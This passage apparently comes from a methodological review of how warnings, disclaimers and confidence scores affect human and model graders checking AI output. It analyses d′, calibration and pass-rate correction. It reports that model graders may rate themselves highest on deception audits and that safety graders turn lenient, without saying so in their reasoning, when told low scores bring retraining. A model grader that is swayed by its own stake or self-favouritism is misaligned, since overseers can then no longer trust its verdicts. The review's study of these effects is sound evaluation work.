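In the first experiment, 175 university students read that the AI offered recommendations to help doctors classify samples. Of these students, 64 also read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, and 52 read that 80% were correct. The other 59 read nothing about its accuracy.

On the ten samples where the AI was wrong, the "20% wrong" group made errors 13% of the time, the "80% correct" group 20% and the uninformed group 29%. Vicente and Matute divided these samples into two blocks of five and found no significant differences between groups in the first block. In the second, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group (p = .022), but the "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from either the uninformed group (p = .262) or the "20% wrong" group (p = .997). The groups did not differ significantly after the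 AI was switched off.

The abstract makes a stronger claim, that "emphasising the risk of AI errors, more than its accuracy" made people less likely to follow bad advice and to acquire the AI's bias. Showing that one framing worked better requires comparing the two, and that comparison found no difference. The claim about acquired bias depends on the second phase, where the error rates of 7%, 13% and 19% were in the expected order but did not differ significantly.

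Vicente and Matute also say that the "20% wrong" message still helped after controlling for which version of the classification rule students had learned. But in that analysis, the difference between the three groups in the first phase was not statistically significant (p = .068).

The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of framing. The p-values for individual comparisons include a strict correction for testing 36 pairs of averages. Without it, the "80% correct" group would also have differed significantly from the uninformed group (p of about .015), but the two framings would still not have differed significantly from each other (p of about .42). Across all ten samples, the "20% wrong" group made seven percentage points fewer errors than the "80% correct" group, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 5 points more to 18 points fewer. It is quite possible that both messages helped,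 one somewhat more than the other. In earlier research by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute cite, both framings made people less willing to accept an AI's suggestions, neither more than the other.

After the task, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. It had been wrong 16.7% of the time. The average estimate was 22.3% in the uninformed group, 27.3% in the "20% wrong" group and 35% in the "80% correct" group. The 35% is odd, because "80% correct" implies an error rate of 20%. That group's estimates also varied the most, so a few students may have entered the AI's accuracy instead of its error rate.

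The students who weren't warned estimated the adviser's error rate most accurately, yet they followed the most bad advice. People can know how often an adviser is wrong without knowing which recommendations to reject. If the "20% wrong" message helped, it probably did so by prompting students to look at the samples more carefully, since those who read it estimated the error rate less accurately.

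### A general warning, tested twice

For the second experiment, Vicente and Matute recruited 198 people online and replaced the percentages with a general warning. Everyone read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. Half also read that AI systems "are not infallible" and may be biased or give wrong advice. This time the AI was always wrong about samples with 60% dark cells.

While the AI was on, warned participants misclassified 17% of those samples and unwarned participants about 30%. After the AI was switched off, the error rates were about 14% and 28%. The overall difference was significant (p = .005), but the warning accounted for only about 4% of the variation in error rates that other factors did not explain (partial eta squared = .039).

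Most of the variation was between individuals, with some people following nearly all the bad advice and others almost none. The 12-point benefit could have come from everyone becoming a little more careful, or from about one person in eight no longer deferring at all. An evaluator would want to know which, because a few highly deferential graders are easier to identify and retrain than a whole panel.

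The third experiment used the same warning with 243 people and added a group that read it but worked without the AI.

| Errors on the samples the AI got wrong | Warned, with AI | Unwarned, with AI | Warned, no AI at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 32% | 35% | 4% |
| Second phase, AI off for everyone | 15% | 24% | 6% |

While the AI was on, the warning made no significant difference. Bad advice raised the error rate by about 31 points among unwarned participants and 28 points among warned ones.

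In the second phase, unwarned participants still made significantly more errors than people who had never seen the AI's advice (p = .001), but warned participants did not (p = .485). Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias people had acquired. This argument is again indirect, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

The two experiments used the same warning and nearly the same task, so their results can be combined. A rough average, weighted towards the more precise result, suggests that the warning prevented about 9 errors per 100 samples while the AI was on (95% confidence interval 1 to 16) and about 12 afterwards (5 to 18). On this estimate, the warning helped, but the third experiment was too small to detect the benefit reliably. Taking away the AI would have prevented about three times as many errors in the first phase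 as the warning did.

In the second experiment, the warning did not significantly change how participants classified the evenly split samples. Warned participants classified 59% of them in the direction of the AI's bias, and unwarned participants 66%. The second and third experiments also found no reliable difference in how readily people followed an AI that wrongly reported disease and one that missed it.

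### Whether people became more discerning

These results leave open whether the warnings helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice or only changed how readily they accepted advice. Vicente and Matute published the figures needed to check, since every error on a sample that the AI got right is a rejection of correct advice. They noted that these errors were similar across groups in the first experiment, but didn't calculate how well each group distinguished correct from incorrect advice.

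The table below does so for the samples with a 60/40 split in either direction. People almost never made errors on the others.

| | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 2.6 |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 2.4 |
| Experiment 1: no information | 29% | 5% | 2.2 |
| Experiment 2: warned | 17% | 6% | 2.5 |
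| Experiment 2: unwarned | 30% | 6% | 2.1 |
| Experiment 3: warned | 32% | 5% | 2.1 |
| Experiment 3: unwarned | 35% | 3% | 2.3 |

In the first two experiments, people who read about errors rejected more of the wrong advice and almost no more of the right advice. Their discrimination improved, unlike that of jurors given the New Jersey instruction. In the third experiment, warned participants accepted slightly less of both right and wrong advice, which looks like a small threshold shift. These d′ values come from group averages, so small differences between them mean little.

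The improvement probably occurred because the task was easy. Suppose a person checks a share v of the advice, accepts the rest, and misjudges a share e of the samples they check. They will then accept 1 − v(1 − e) of the wrong advice and reject v × e of the right advice.

If e, the error rate when a person checks advice, is 4%, raising v, the share of advice checked, from 70% to 85% cuts the acceptance of wrong advice from 33% to 18%, while the rejection of right advice rises only from 2.8% to 3.4%. If the person is guessing, so that e is 50%, the same extra checking lowers acceptance of wrong advice and raises rejection of right advice by 7.5 points each. A warning that led to this extra checking would therefore help people tell right advice from wrong in the first case, but would only make them more likely to reject any advice in the second.

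In this model, checking replaces the AI's answer with the person's own, so it raises accuracy only if the person is wrong less often than the AI. Vicente and Matute's participants easily met that condition. Recchia and colleagues' novices did not, because their first guesses were wrong 45% of the time, compared with 25% for the AI. Persuading them to rely more on their own guesses would have lowered their accuracy. By the same arithmetic, doing so would have been worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer were at least two and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

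In the model, everyone who checks a sample acts on what they see, but in practice some people may not. Vicente and Matute suggest that people sometimes follow an AI against their own judgement because they expect to be blamed if they overrule it and turn out to be wrong. A warning about AI errors might help these people by giving them an excuse to disagree.

### A disclaimer attached to every answer

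In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested warnings on harder questions. They recruited 400 people online to answer two difficult logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and to estimate how many beans were in two glass jars. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers arranged for half of the LSAT advice to be wrong.

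One group saw plain advice. Another saw a disclaimer under every piece of advice, with a reminder to verify it and the words "I may not have complete information about your context". For a third group, the researchers highlighted words the model had given a low probability. A fourth group saw the model's reasoning without the recommended answer, which they had to work out themselves.

The table gives the LSAT results for cases where the advice contradicted a participant's first answer. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates.

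| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

All three interventions made people follow wrong advice less often, but only the disclaimer did so without also making them follow right advice less often. Bo and colleagues judge success by the first column divided by the second, a ratio that rose from 1.17 to 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = .04). The ratio is flawed because it can also rise when people become more reluctant to take any advice, but reluctance can't explain this result, since people who saw the disclaimer followed slightly more of the right advice.

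The disclaimer also made people's confidence more accurate. Among participants who switched to the model's answer, only those who saw the disclaimer gained less confidence when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The disclaimer added very little time, whereas people who had to work out the implied answer took considerably longer.

The evidence is still thin. It comes from two LSAT questions, and the improvement in the ratio is one of 36 comparisons, about two of which would be significant by chance alone. The scoring also overstates the disclaimer's benefit. It counted participants as relying on themselves appropriately when they kept a wrong answer instead of switching to a different wrong answer. Only 36% of first answers were right, so many of the apparent successes left the participant with a wrong answer. The groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly.

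When people estimated the number of beans in jars, the disclaimer made them move less towards the model's estimate, but it did not significantly improve their ability to tell good estimates from bad ones. Bo and colleagues also measured how often people adopted an estimate almost completely. People who saw the disclaimer did so for 21% of the bad estimates and 39% of the good ones, compared with 32% and 47% for people who did not see it. The drop for good estimates was not significant, but a general reluctance to follow the model would explain both drops. People also had less to check the model's advice against than they did with the LSAT questions, where the whole argument is on the page, because many of the beans are hidden behind others.

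Interface changes that contain no warning can have the same limitation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time. With one version of its interface, people followed 67.8% of its correct advice and overrode 43.8% of its wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. They trusted the adviser more with the second version but were hardly any better at telling its correct advice from its wrong advice. In a master's thesis, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) added a cautionary cue to AI advice about whether news items were true. People who saw the cue agreed less with wrong advice and possibly less with right advice too, although the statistical evidence for both effects was weak.

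### Asking people whether a disclaimer influenced them

Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that disclaimers can make people more confident in AI-generated information. In the study, 52 respondents rated short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI on five-point scales. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and the rest had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. The position made no significant difference to how much respondents said the disclaimer had influenced them.

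When asked to rate the disclaimer's influence, respondents gave an average of 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, and averages between 3.23 and 3.40 when there was one. The question therefore mostly measured something other than the disclaimer's influence.

Todkar also reports signs of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring familiar notices. The paragraphs about AI received an average rating of 3.11 with the banner and 3.12 without any disclaimer. With about 40 ratings in each condition, a difference of 0.01 is meaningless.

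The argument about overconfidence relies largely on written comments, such as one from a respondent who thought a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. Some people may react this way, but the reported results compare trust between subjects and between persuasive and neutral paragraphs, not between paragraphs with and without a disclaimer. Respondents also had no right and wrong advice to tell apart, so greater trust could have been justified. Most respondents were men and most had a master's degree, so the results are harder to apply to the general public.

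### Teachers who corrected a wrong mark

In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to each give a new mark to one student exercise. The exercise came with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI system, and a list beside it showed which of the student's five answers were correct. The proposed mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct and the fair mark was 2.

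A teacher who left the proposed mark unchanged would be three points from the fair one.

| Average distance from the fair mark | Attributed to a colleague | Attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient mark (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label increased the remaining error in harsh marks by 22%, a difference of 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50) after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics. The simple averages in the table differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The label made no significant difference for lenient marks, and an additional test confirmed that its effect depended on whether the marks were harsh or lenient.

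The label affected teachers' final marks less than the proposed mark did. Even when the proposed mark supposedly came from a colleague, teachers stopped well short of correcting it to the fair mark, which they could work out by counting the correct answers. They also left more error in lenient marks than in harsh ones, whoever had supposedly given them. Some teachers may have thought the student deserved credit for effort, but the AI label had a similar effect when the researchers set the fair mark a point higher or lower.

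The reason the label mattered is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of its effect to teachers' belief in the AI's ability. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying that choice.

If the result extends to evaluations, human reviewers may be slow to correct an overly strict model grader like the one in *Beyond Case Law*. But no teacher saw a correct mark, so the experiment can't show whether the AI label caused a threshold shift, in which people also became more willing to leave correct marks alone.

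The experiment didn't test a warning either. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) says that future projects will examine whether simple, low-cost interventions can change how teachers use AI tools.

### When a warning is likely to help

Results were best when people could check the advice against something in front of them, such as the cells in a sample or the reasoning in an LSAT answer. This suggests giving graders the source document or a program they can run, along with the warning. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations made people trust both right and wrong suggestions more, while sources encouraged them to accept right ones and reject wrong ones. However, the teachers had everything they needed to find the fair mark and still left much of the error uncorrected. A reviewer may need to be told to count the correct answers before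 looking at the proposed mark, though Goulas and colleagues did not test such an instruction.

None of the warnings told people where the AI was likely to be wrong. In Vicente and Matute's task, all ten errors were among the 20 samples, out of 60, that had a 60/40 split. Telling people to recheck any sample whose colours were nearly even would have covered every error and only a third of the samples. Helm's jury experiment gives some reason to expect that naming the fault would help, but nobody has yet tried it with this task. An evaluator would also have to find the fault first, usually by checking a sample of the AI's verdicts by hand.

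The effect of timing is uncertain, because none of these experiments gave the same warning at different times. Vicente and Matute's participants read the warning before seeing any advice. In the first experiment, the uninformed students followed more bad advice as the task went on, while the informed groups followed about the same amount throughout. An early warning may therefore stop people from becoming complacent after a run of good advice. Bo and colleagues showed their disclaimer with the advice, after participants had committed to their own answer. Committing to an answer first can make people think harder even without a disclaimer, so the disclaimer might help graders less if they see the model's verdict first.

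The experiments were also too short to show whether a warning wears off. Vicente and Matute's online participants finished in about 14 minutes, and Bo and colleagues' participants saw only four pieces of advice. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a disclaimer that appears under every answer, as hospital staff can stop noticing alarms that are usually false. They suggest varying the wording or showing the disclaimer only where errors are common. An evaluator could measure any decline in attention by placing outputs with known errors throughout a long grading session and comparing how many the graders catch early and late.

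A warning also has to suit the AI system. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model. An evaluator who keeps the same warning after moving to a better model grader may likewise make people trust it too little. Once the grader makes fewer mistakes than the people checking it, encouraging them to overrule it will tend to make the final verdicts less accurate.

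## Model graders told to be strict or careful, and the confidence they state

An evaluator can rerun a model grader on the same outputs with new instructions, and any change in the verdicts beyond ordinary run-to-run variation must come from the instructions. People remember what they have already judged, so most trials that test warnings on people compare different groups.

### Three deception rates for the same transcripts

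*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft pipeline for auditing AI systems. The pipeline keeps a written specification of the choices behind a reported rate, so an auditor can change one choice without changing the others. The researchers used it to measure how often GPT-5.5 avoids deceiving a user. Grok-4.3 played the user in 120 conversations of up to six turns, in which it might, for example, state a false premise or challenge a contradiction. A grader then applied ten criteria, and a transcript counted as compliant only if it passed every relevant one.

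On the same 120 transcripts, the compliance rate was 80% with Claude Opus 4.7 as the grader, 82% with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Grok-4.3. Five repeat runs of the GPT-5.5 grader gave between 81% and 83%, so random variation between runs doesn't explain Grok-4.3's higher figure. The usual 90% confidence interval around the GPT-5.5 figure is about 75% to 87%, which excludes Grok-4.3's figure. The interval accounts for the small number of transcripts but not for the choice of grader.

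GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 flagged transcripts at similar rates but often disagreed about which ones to flag. Of the 36 transcripts that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 10. If they had differed only in how much evidence they required, the less cautious grader would have flagged nearly every transcript that the other did. Instead, Opus 4.7 more often flagged mild concessions to a pushy user, and GPT-5.5 more often flagged factual lapses.

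The researchers also had the same three models take the role of the audited system.

| Grader | Compliance rate of GPT-5.5 | Compliance rate of Opus 4.7 | Compliance rate of Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok-4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each ranked themselves first. That may be favouritism, or each model may behave well by the same standard it applies to others. The study has no reference labels, so it can't show which explanation is right or which grader was most accurate.

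### What a stricter standard of evidence shows

Fogliato and colleagues then kept the grader and the transcripts fixed and changed only how much evidence the grader needed before flagging one of the six kinds of deceptive behaviour. They did this only with GPT-5.5 grading GPT-5.5. Compliance was about 80% when the grader flagged any plausible sign of deception. It rose above 90% under a stricter standard of evidence, which was more lenient towards the system because the grader flagged only direct and unambiguous evidence.

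The rise from 82% to over 90% means that at least ten transcripts changed from non-compliant to compliant. The new instruction corrected false rejections if those transcripts were honest and created false acceptances if they were deceptive, but the rate would rise by the same amount in either case. The instruction only told the grader how to settle doubtful cases and gave it no new way to recognise deception, so the natural reading is that the grader's threshold shifted. An evaluator who wants to claim better grading needs reference labels to show that the grader became better at telling honest transcripts from deceptive ones.

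The way a rubric combines its criteria can have a similar effect. If a grader wrongly flags each criterion with probability α, independently, it will fail an honest transcript on k criteria with probability

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

If a response must pass ten criteria, and a grader wrongly fails 2% of responses on each one, a perfectly honest system would score 82%, assuming the errors are independent. Real errors probably aren't, and all ten criteria seldom apply at once, but splitting a rubric into finer criteria can lower the reported rate even if the system hasn't changed.

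Whether a grader should be stricter depends on the mistakes it usually makes. *OSReward* (2026) tested model graders on tasks in which an AI system operates a computer. False acceptances outnumbered false rejections by three to one, or about two to one for the strongest graders, and the most common error was accepting an unfinished task. Telling these graders to reject when in doubt may help, but it would have made the graders that Chen and colleagues studied worse, because they already rejected too many correct recommendations.

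### Warning a grader about a particular bias

*The Silent Judge* (2025) and similar studies attach an irrelevant cue to an answer and check whether the verdict changes. *The Silent Judge* found that model graders favoured answers labelled as human over those labelled as machine-written, and answers dated 2025 over those dated 1950. Such biases persist in newer models. In twelve tests, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that the median grader among five language models from 2026 changed 9.7 verdicts per 100 beyond what chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o.

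Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested whether warning graders about a bias helps them avoid it. Claude Opus 4.6 and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, judged 500 items for each of seven biases. The warning named and explained the bias. For length, it said that a longer answer is not necessarily more correct and that the grader should not penalise a short one. The researchers also tried a second pass without the warning, in which the grader reviewed its first verdict for signs of the bias and decided again.

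The table shows accuracy averaged over the three graders, except for order, where it shows the average share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

| Bias | Standard prompt | With warning | Second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations and academic language | 67.0% | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| Confident tone | 94.7% | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| Professional formatting | 94.7% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
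| Length | 88.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
| Order | 83.7% | 85.3% | 85.9% |
| Majority opinion | 91.3% | 93.9% | 95.5% |
| Positive sentiment | 83.8% | 86.0% | 87.2% |

The warning helped in only 13 of the 21 combinations of grader and bias, though Yin and colleagues describe its improvements as consistent. It made no difference in one combination and did slight harm in seven, including all three that involved formatting. Most of the harmful changes were tiny, and those for formatting affected two to four verdicts in 500.

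The large gain was on citations, where the warning raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 78.8% to 90.6% and Gemma from 51.0%, no better than guessing, to 74.8%. The standard prompt had already told the graders to avoid any potential bias and be as objective as possible. The specific warning removed many errors that this general caution had left, which fits the jury experiments, where naming the fault seemed to help.

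But the researchers always put the invented citations on the wrong answer and rewrote the right one to sound casual or unsure. A grader that responded to the warning by distrusting every citation would have scored 100%. The tests of confident tone and formatting have the same weakness. To rule out such blanket distrust, half of the citations would have to support right answers. Until someone runs that test, we won't know whether a grader given this warning undervalues well-sourced work.

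A warning about length carries a similar risk, because graders don't all have the same bias. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models preferred the longer answer, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. Telling Claude Sonnet 4 not to favour long answers might therefore strengthen its bias towards short ones.

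### Telling a grader what its verdict will cause

Evaluators may also influence a grader by mentioning what its grades will lead to. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three open-weight models classify 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. They then repeated the task with an added sentence about the consequences for the model that wrote the responses. In one version, they told the graders that low scores would lead to that model being retrained.

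The table shows how that sentence changed the verdicts on responses to prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates.

| Grader | Safe responses flagged | Subtly harmful responses flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.0% → 7.3% | 38.7% → 32.7% | 0.99 → 1.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 9.4% → 6.0% | 33.1% → 26.0% | 0.88 → 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.0% → 12.0% | 38.7% → 32.7% | 0.79 → 0.73 |

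Gupta and colleagues treat the missed harmful responses as a corruption of the verdicts, but the graders also wrongly flagged fewer safe responses, so this is another threshold shift. The exception was the largest effect, which occurred when DeepSeek-R1 was told that high scores would lead to the model's release to millions of users. It flagged 23.3% of the subtly harmful responses instead of 33.1%, while its flags on safe responses barely fell, so its d′ dropped from 0.88 to 0.67. With 150 responses of each kind, even that drop could be partly due to chance.

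The overall evidence of leniency is a little weaker than it looks. The researchers count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, but that includes comparisons that showed no change, and each grader's three messages share a single baseline. Their search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning is more useful to an evaluator. It found no mention of the consequences in 4,560 judgements, so reading a grader's reasoning may not reveal their influence, and it is simpler to leave the consequences out of the prompt.

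### Changing the procedure instead

An evaluator can remove the cues behind some biases. The labels in *The Silent Judge*, for example, can't affect a grader that isn't told who wrote an answer or when. Order can't be hidden, but the evaluator can run the grader twice, swapping the answers' positions, then keep the verdict if both runs agree and record a tie if they don't.

Running the grader a second time with the answers swapped works better than asking it to ignore their order. When Yin and colleagues swapped the answers, Claude Opus 4.6 changed 14.4% of its verdicts even with a warning about position, slightly more than the 12.6% it changed without one. The swap identifies the verdicts that depend on order, but it doesn't improve the grader's judgement.

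Soumik found almost no position bias, which seems to contradict this, but his test used pairs of identical answers, which a grader can easily recognise as a tie. He also subtracted preferences for the second position from preferences for the first, so a grader whose verdicts often depended on the order could still show no bias if it favoured each position equally often.

Soumik also compared grading procedures on 400 pairs of chatbot replies with human verdicts. The best one combined swapping the order of the replies, a rubric and step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 points, to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points, to 71.0%. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points. Some of the benefit of swapping may come from recording more ties, since some of the human verdicts were ties.

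In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the second pass improved 20 of the 21 combinations. It helped especially with length, where the warning had done nothing and Gemma's score rose from 76.4% to 91.6%. Some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning rather than from looking for bias, because the second pass required graders to reason in writing, while the standard prompt told them not to explain their choice. The second pass did worse than the warning on citations. Claude would identify a citation as false and still judge its first verdict unbiased, because the wrong answer addressed the question more directly.

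The largest bias Soumik measured was a preference for formatted text. Two people chose the formatted version of the same content 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model graders chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. An evaluator could strip the formatting before grading, but none of the nine strategies he compared included this step.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

None of these measures shows which of the remaining verdicts are wrong, but a confidence score for each verdict might. The simplest way to get one is to ask the grader for a number. The evaluator can also read the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible verdicts, such as "A" and "B", before it produced one, or ask the same question ten times and count how often the most common verdict appears.

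Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied all three methods to 14 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, using JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. They grouped the verdicts by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. A perfectly calibrated grader has an error of zero. GPT-4o had an error of 39 points when it stated its confidence in words, 45 with token probabilities and 47 with repeated questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had an error of 12 points with stated confidence.

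GPT-4o was right on 49.7% of the pairs and Mistral-Nemo on 20.3%. Each pair has two possible answers, so a grader that guessed would get about half right. The scoring must therefore have counted something besides wrong choices as errors, perhaps inconsistent or unusable replies, which would make the graders look more overconfident than they were.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, proposed a fourth method called simulated annotators. They prompted the grader five times, each time with a few examples of one person's past preferences, and averaged the resulting probabilities. When the simulated annotators disagreed, confidence was low. On one set of chatbot replies, this cut GPT-4's calibration error from about 22 points to 9.5. But when the researchers replaced the people's preferences with random ones, the error still fell to 11.3 points. Most of the gain therefore came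 from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating particular people.

### Two graders nearly tied where one was confident

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied JEV, a service from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. They took the highest probability as JEV's confidence and compared its verdicts with those of GPT-6 Astra, which costs 277 times as much per judgement.

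| JEV's confidence | Items | JEV correct | GPT-6 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 3,744 | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| Below 0.9 | 1,106 | 67.7% | 75.0% |

Where JEV was confident, paying for GPT-6 would have gained nothing, though by the benchmarks' labels about 200 of the 3,744 confident verdicts were wrong. The two graders shared many of these errors. On the 2,332 items where JEV's confidence was 1, they were both right or both wrong on all but two. Some of the shared errors are probably faults in the labels. When a member of the team rechecked 26 answers about factual support that both graders had supposedly misjudged, the evidence contradicted the label on 24.

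JEV's confidence also indicated which of its verdicts depended on the order within a pair. Reversing the order in 1,850 pairs changed 95 verdicts, and JEV had been at least 90% confident in only three of those. Qwen3.5 had been that confident in 70% of its changed verdicts, so a 90% cut-off would have missed most of them.

### Passing doubtful verdicts to a stronger grader

These results suggest using the cheap grader for clear cases and a better one for the rest, as Li and colleagues did for pairs of answers.

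1. JEV judges each pair in both orders, and the evaluator averages the two probabilities for each answer.
2. If the higher average reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, the evaluator accepts JEV's verdict.
3. Otherwise GPT-6 judges the pair without seeing JEV's verdict, and its own verdict is final.

On 1,610 pairs not used to set the threshold, JEV sent 31.5% to GPT-6. The combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. It could beat GPT-6 because the two graders made different mistakes on some of the pairs. In a live test on 570 pairs from two harder sets, JEV alone scored 76.1%. The combination matched GPT-6's 90.2%, but it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and so saved only a quarter of the cost.

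The threshold has to come from a hand-checked sample, and Jung and colleagues show how to choose one with a guarantee. Suppose an evaluator wants the accepted verdicts to match the human majority at least 90% of the time. The evaluator starts with a very high threshold, counts how often the grader disagreed with people on the items above it, and calculates an upper confidence bound for the true disagreement rate. The evaluator then lowers the threshold and repeats the calculation until the bound exceeds 10%, and uses the last threshold before that happened. If 200 items are above the threshold and the bound has 90% confidence, 14 disagreements (7%) are acceptable and 15 are too many.

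The chosen threshold is therefore guaranteed to reach the target agreement on accepted verdicts in at least 90% of such samples. Jung and colleagues tested this on summaries of online posts, with 500 hand-checked items and 1,000 random splits of the data. Their series of three graders met the target in 90.8% of runs and accepted 55.7% of the items. GPT-4 alone, with a threshold chosen from the raw disagreement rate and no safety margin, met the target in only 47.5% of runs. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern. Thresholds chosen from raw estimates lost more than two points of accuracy in 40% to 50% of their simulations, and adding a margin cut this share to about 5% with roughly 100 labels.

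The guarantee requires the hand-checked items to come from the same population as the items the grader will judge later. It also covers the average over all accepted verdicts, so it can fail for one kind of question while holding overall. Li and colleagues chose one threshold for a different, stronger grader on a sample with only 32 difficult pairs. It did well on ordinary pairs but lost 4.8 points on the difficult ones. The guarantee is of agreement with the human majority, so if most people fall for a persuasive wrong answer, the accepted verdicts may repeat their mistake.

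Confidence is least useful when something misleads the grader without making it unsure. Among pairs where JEV's confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95, it erred on 26 of 151 when the wrong answer was written more elaborately, and on 7 of 136 when the two answers shared a style. On free-form replies with no source to check them against, JEV and two GPT models were right between 53.5% and 56% of the time, with an average confidence above 90%. JEV's confidence on these replies was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so no confidence threshold would have helped.

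An evaluator can also send doubtful items to a person, but people often disagree about these items. Jung and colleagues found that their graders tended to decline to judge items that people also considered subjective, so one reviewer's verdict may not settle the matter. The reviewer should judge before seeing the model's verdict, as GPT-6 did, because people often don't fully correct a mark proposed to them.

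Reviewers should also see a random sample of the confident verdicts, because errors among these are never escalated. At JEV's error rate on its confident items, a sample of 200 would contain about 11 mistakes. The same sample can help correct the reported pass rate.

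## Correcting a pass rate for the grader's errors

Suppose a model grader accepts 760 of 1,000 outputs, a pass rate of 76%. The evaluator has estimated from a hand-checked sample that the grader accepts 90% of correct outputs and rejects 80% of wrong ones. With those two rates, the evaluator can estimate the pass rate that a faultless grader would have reported. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting this corrected figure, with an interval that allows for uncertainty about the grader's error rates.

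### Deriving the correction

Let θ be the true share of right outputs, q₁ the probability that the grader accepts a right output, and q₀ the probability that it rejects a wrong one. The grader accepts some outputs correctly and others by mistake, so the expected pass rate is

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (1 − q₀) + θ × (q₀ + q₁ − 1), and therefore

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

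In the example, θ = 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80. To check this, suppose 800 outputs are right and 200 are wrong. The grader accepts 720 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones, 760 in total. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The raw score is too low here, but the same grader would score a weaker model too high. A model that was right 30% of the time would score 41%, and one that was right 90% of the time would score 83%. The grader would therefore shrink a true gap of 60 points to 42.

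The formula fails when q₀ + q₁ = 1, because the grader then accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate and its verdicts give no information about θ. The formula can also give impossible results. If the grader in the example had accepted 93% of the outputs, the corrected rate would be 104%, which Lee and colleagues' method cuts to 100%.

### How wide the interval becomes

The corrected rate depends on three estimates, and each of them could be wrong. With n test outputs and a hand-checked sample of m₁ right and m₀ wrong outputs, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

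[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Suppose the hand-checked sample contains 100 right and 100 wrong outputs. The three terms in the square brackets are then as follows.

| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on the test outputs | 0.76 × 0.24 / 1,000 = 0.000182 | 22% |
| Rate of rejecting wrong outputs | 0.2² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.000064 | 8% |
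| Rate of accepting right outputs | 0.8² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 100 = 0.000576 | 70% |

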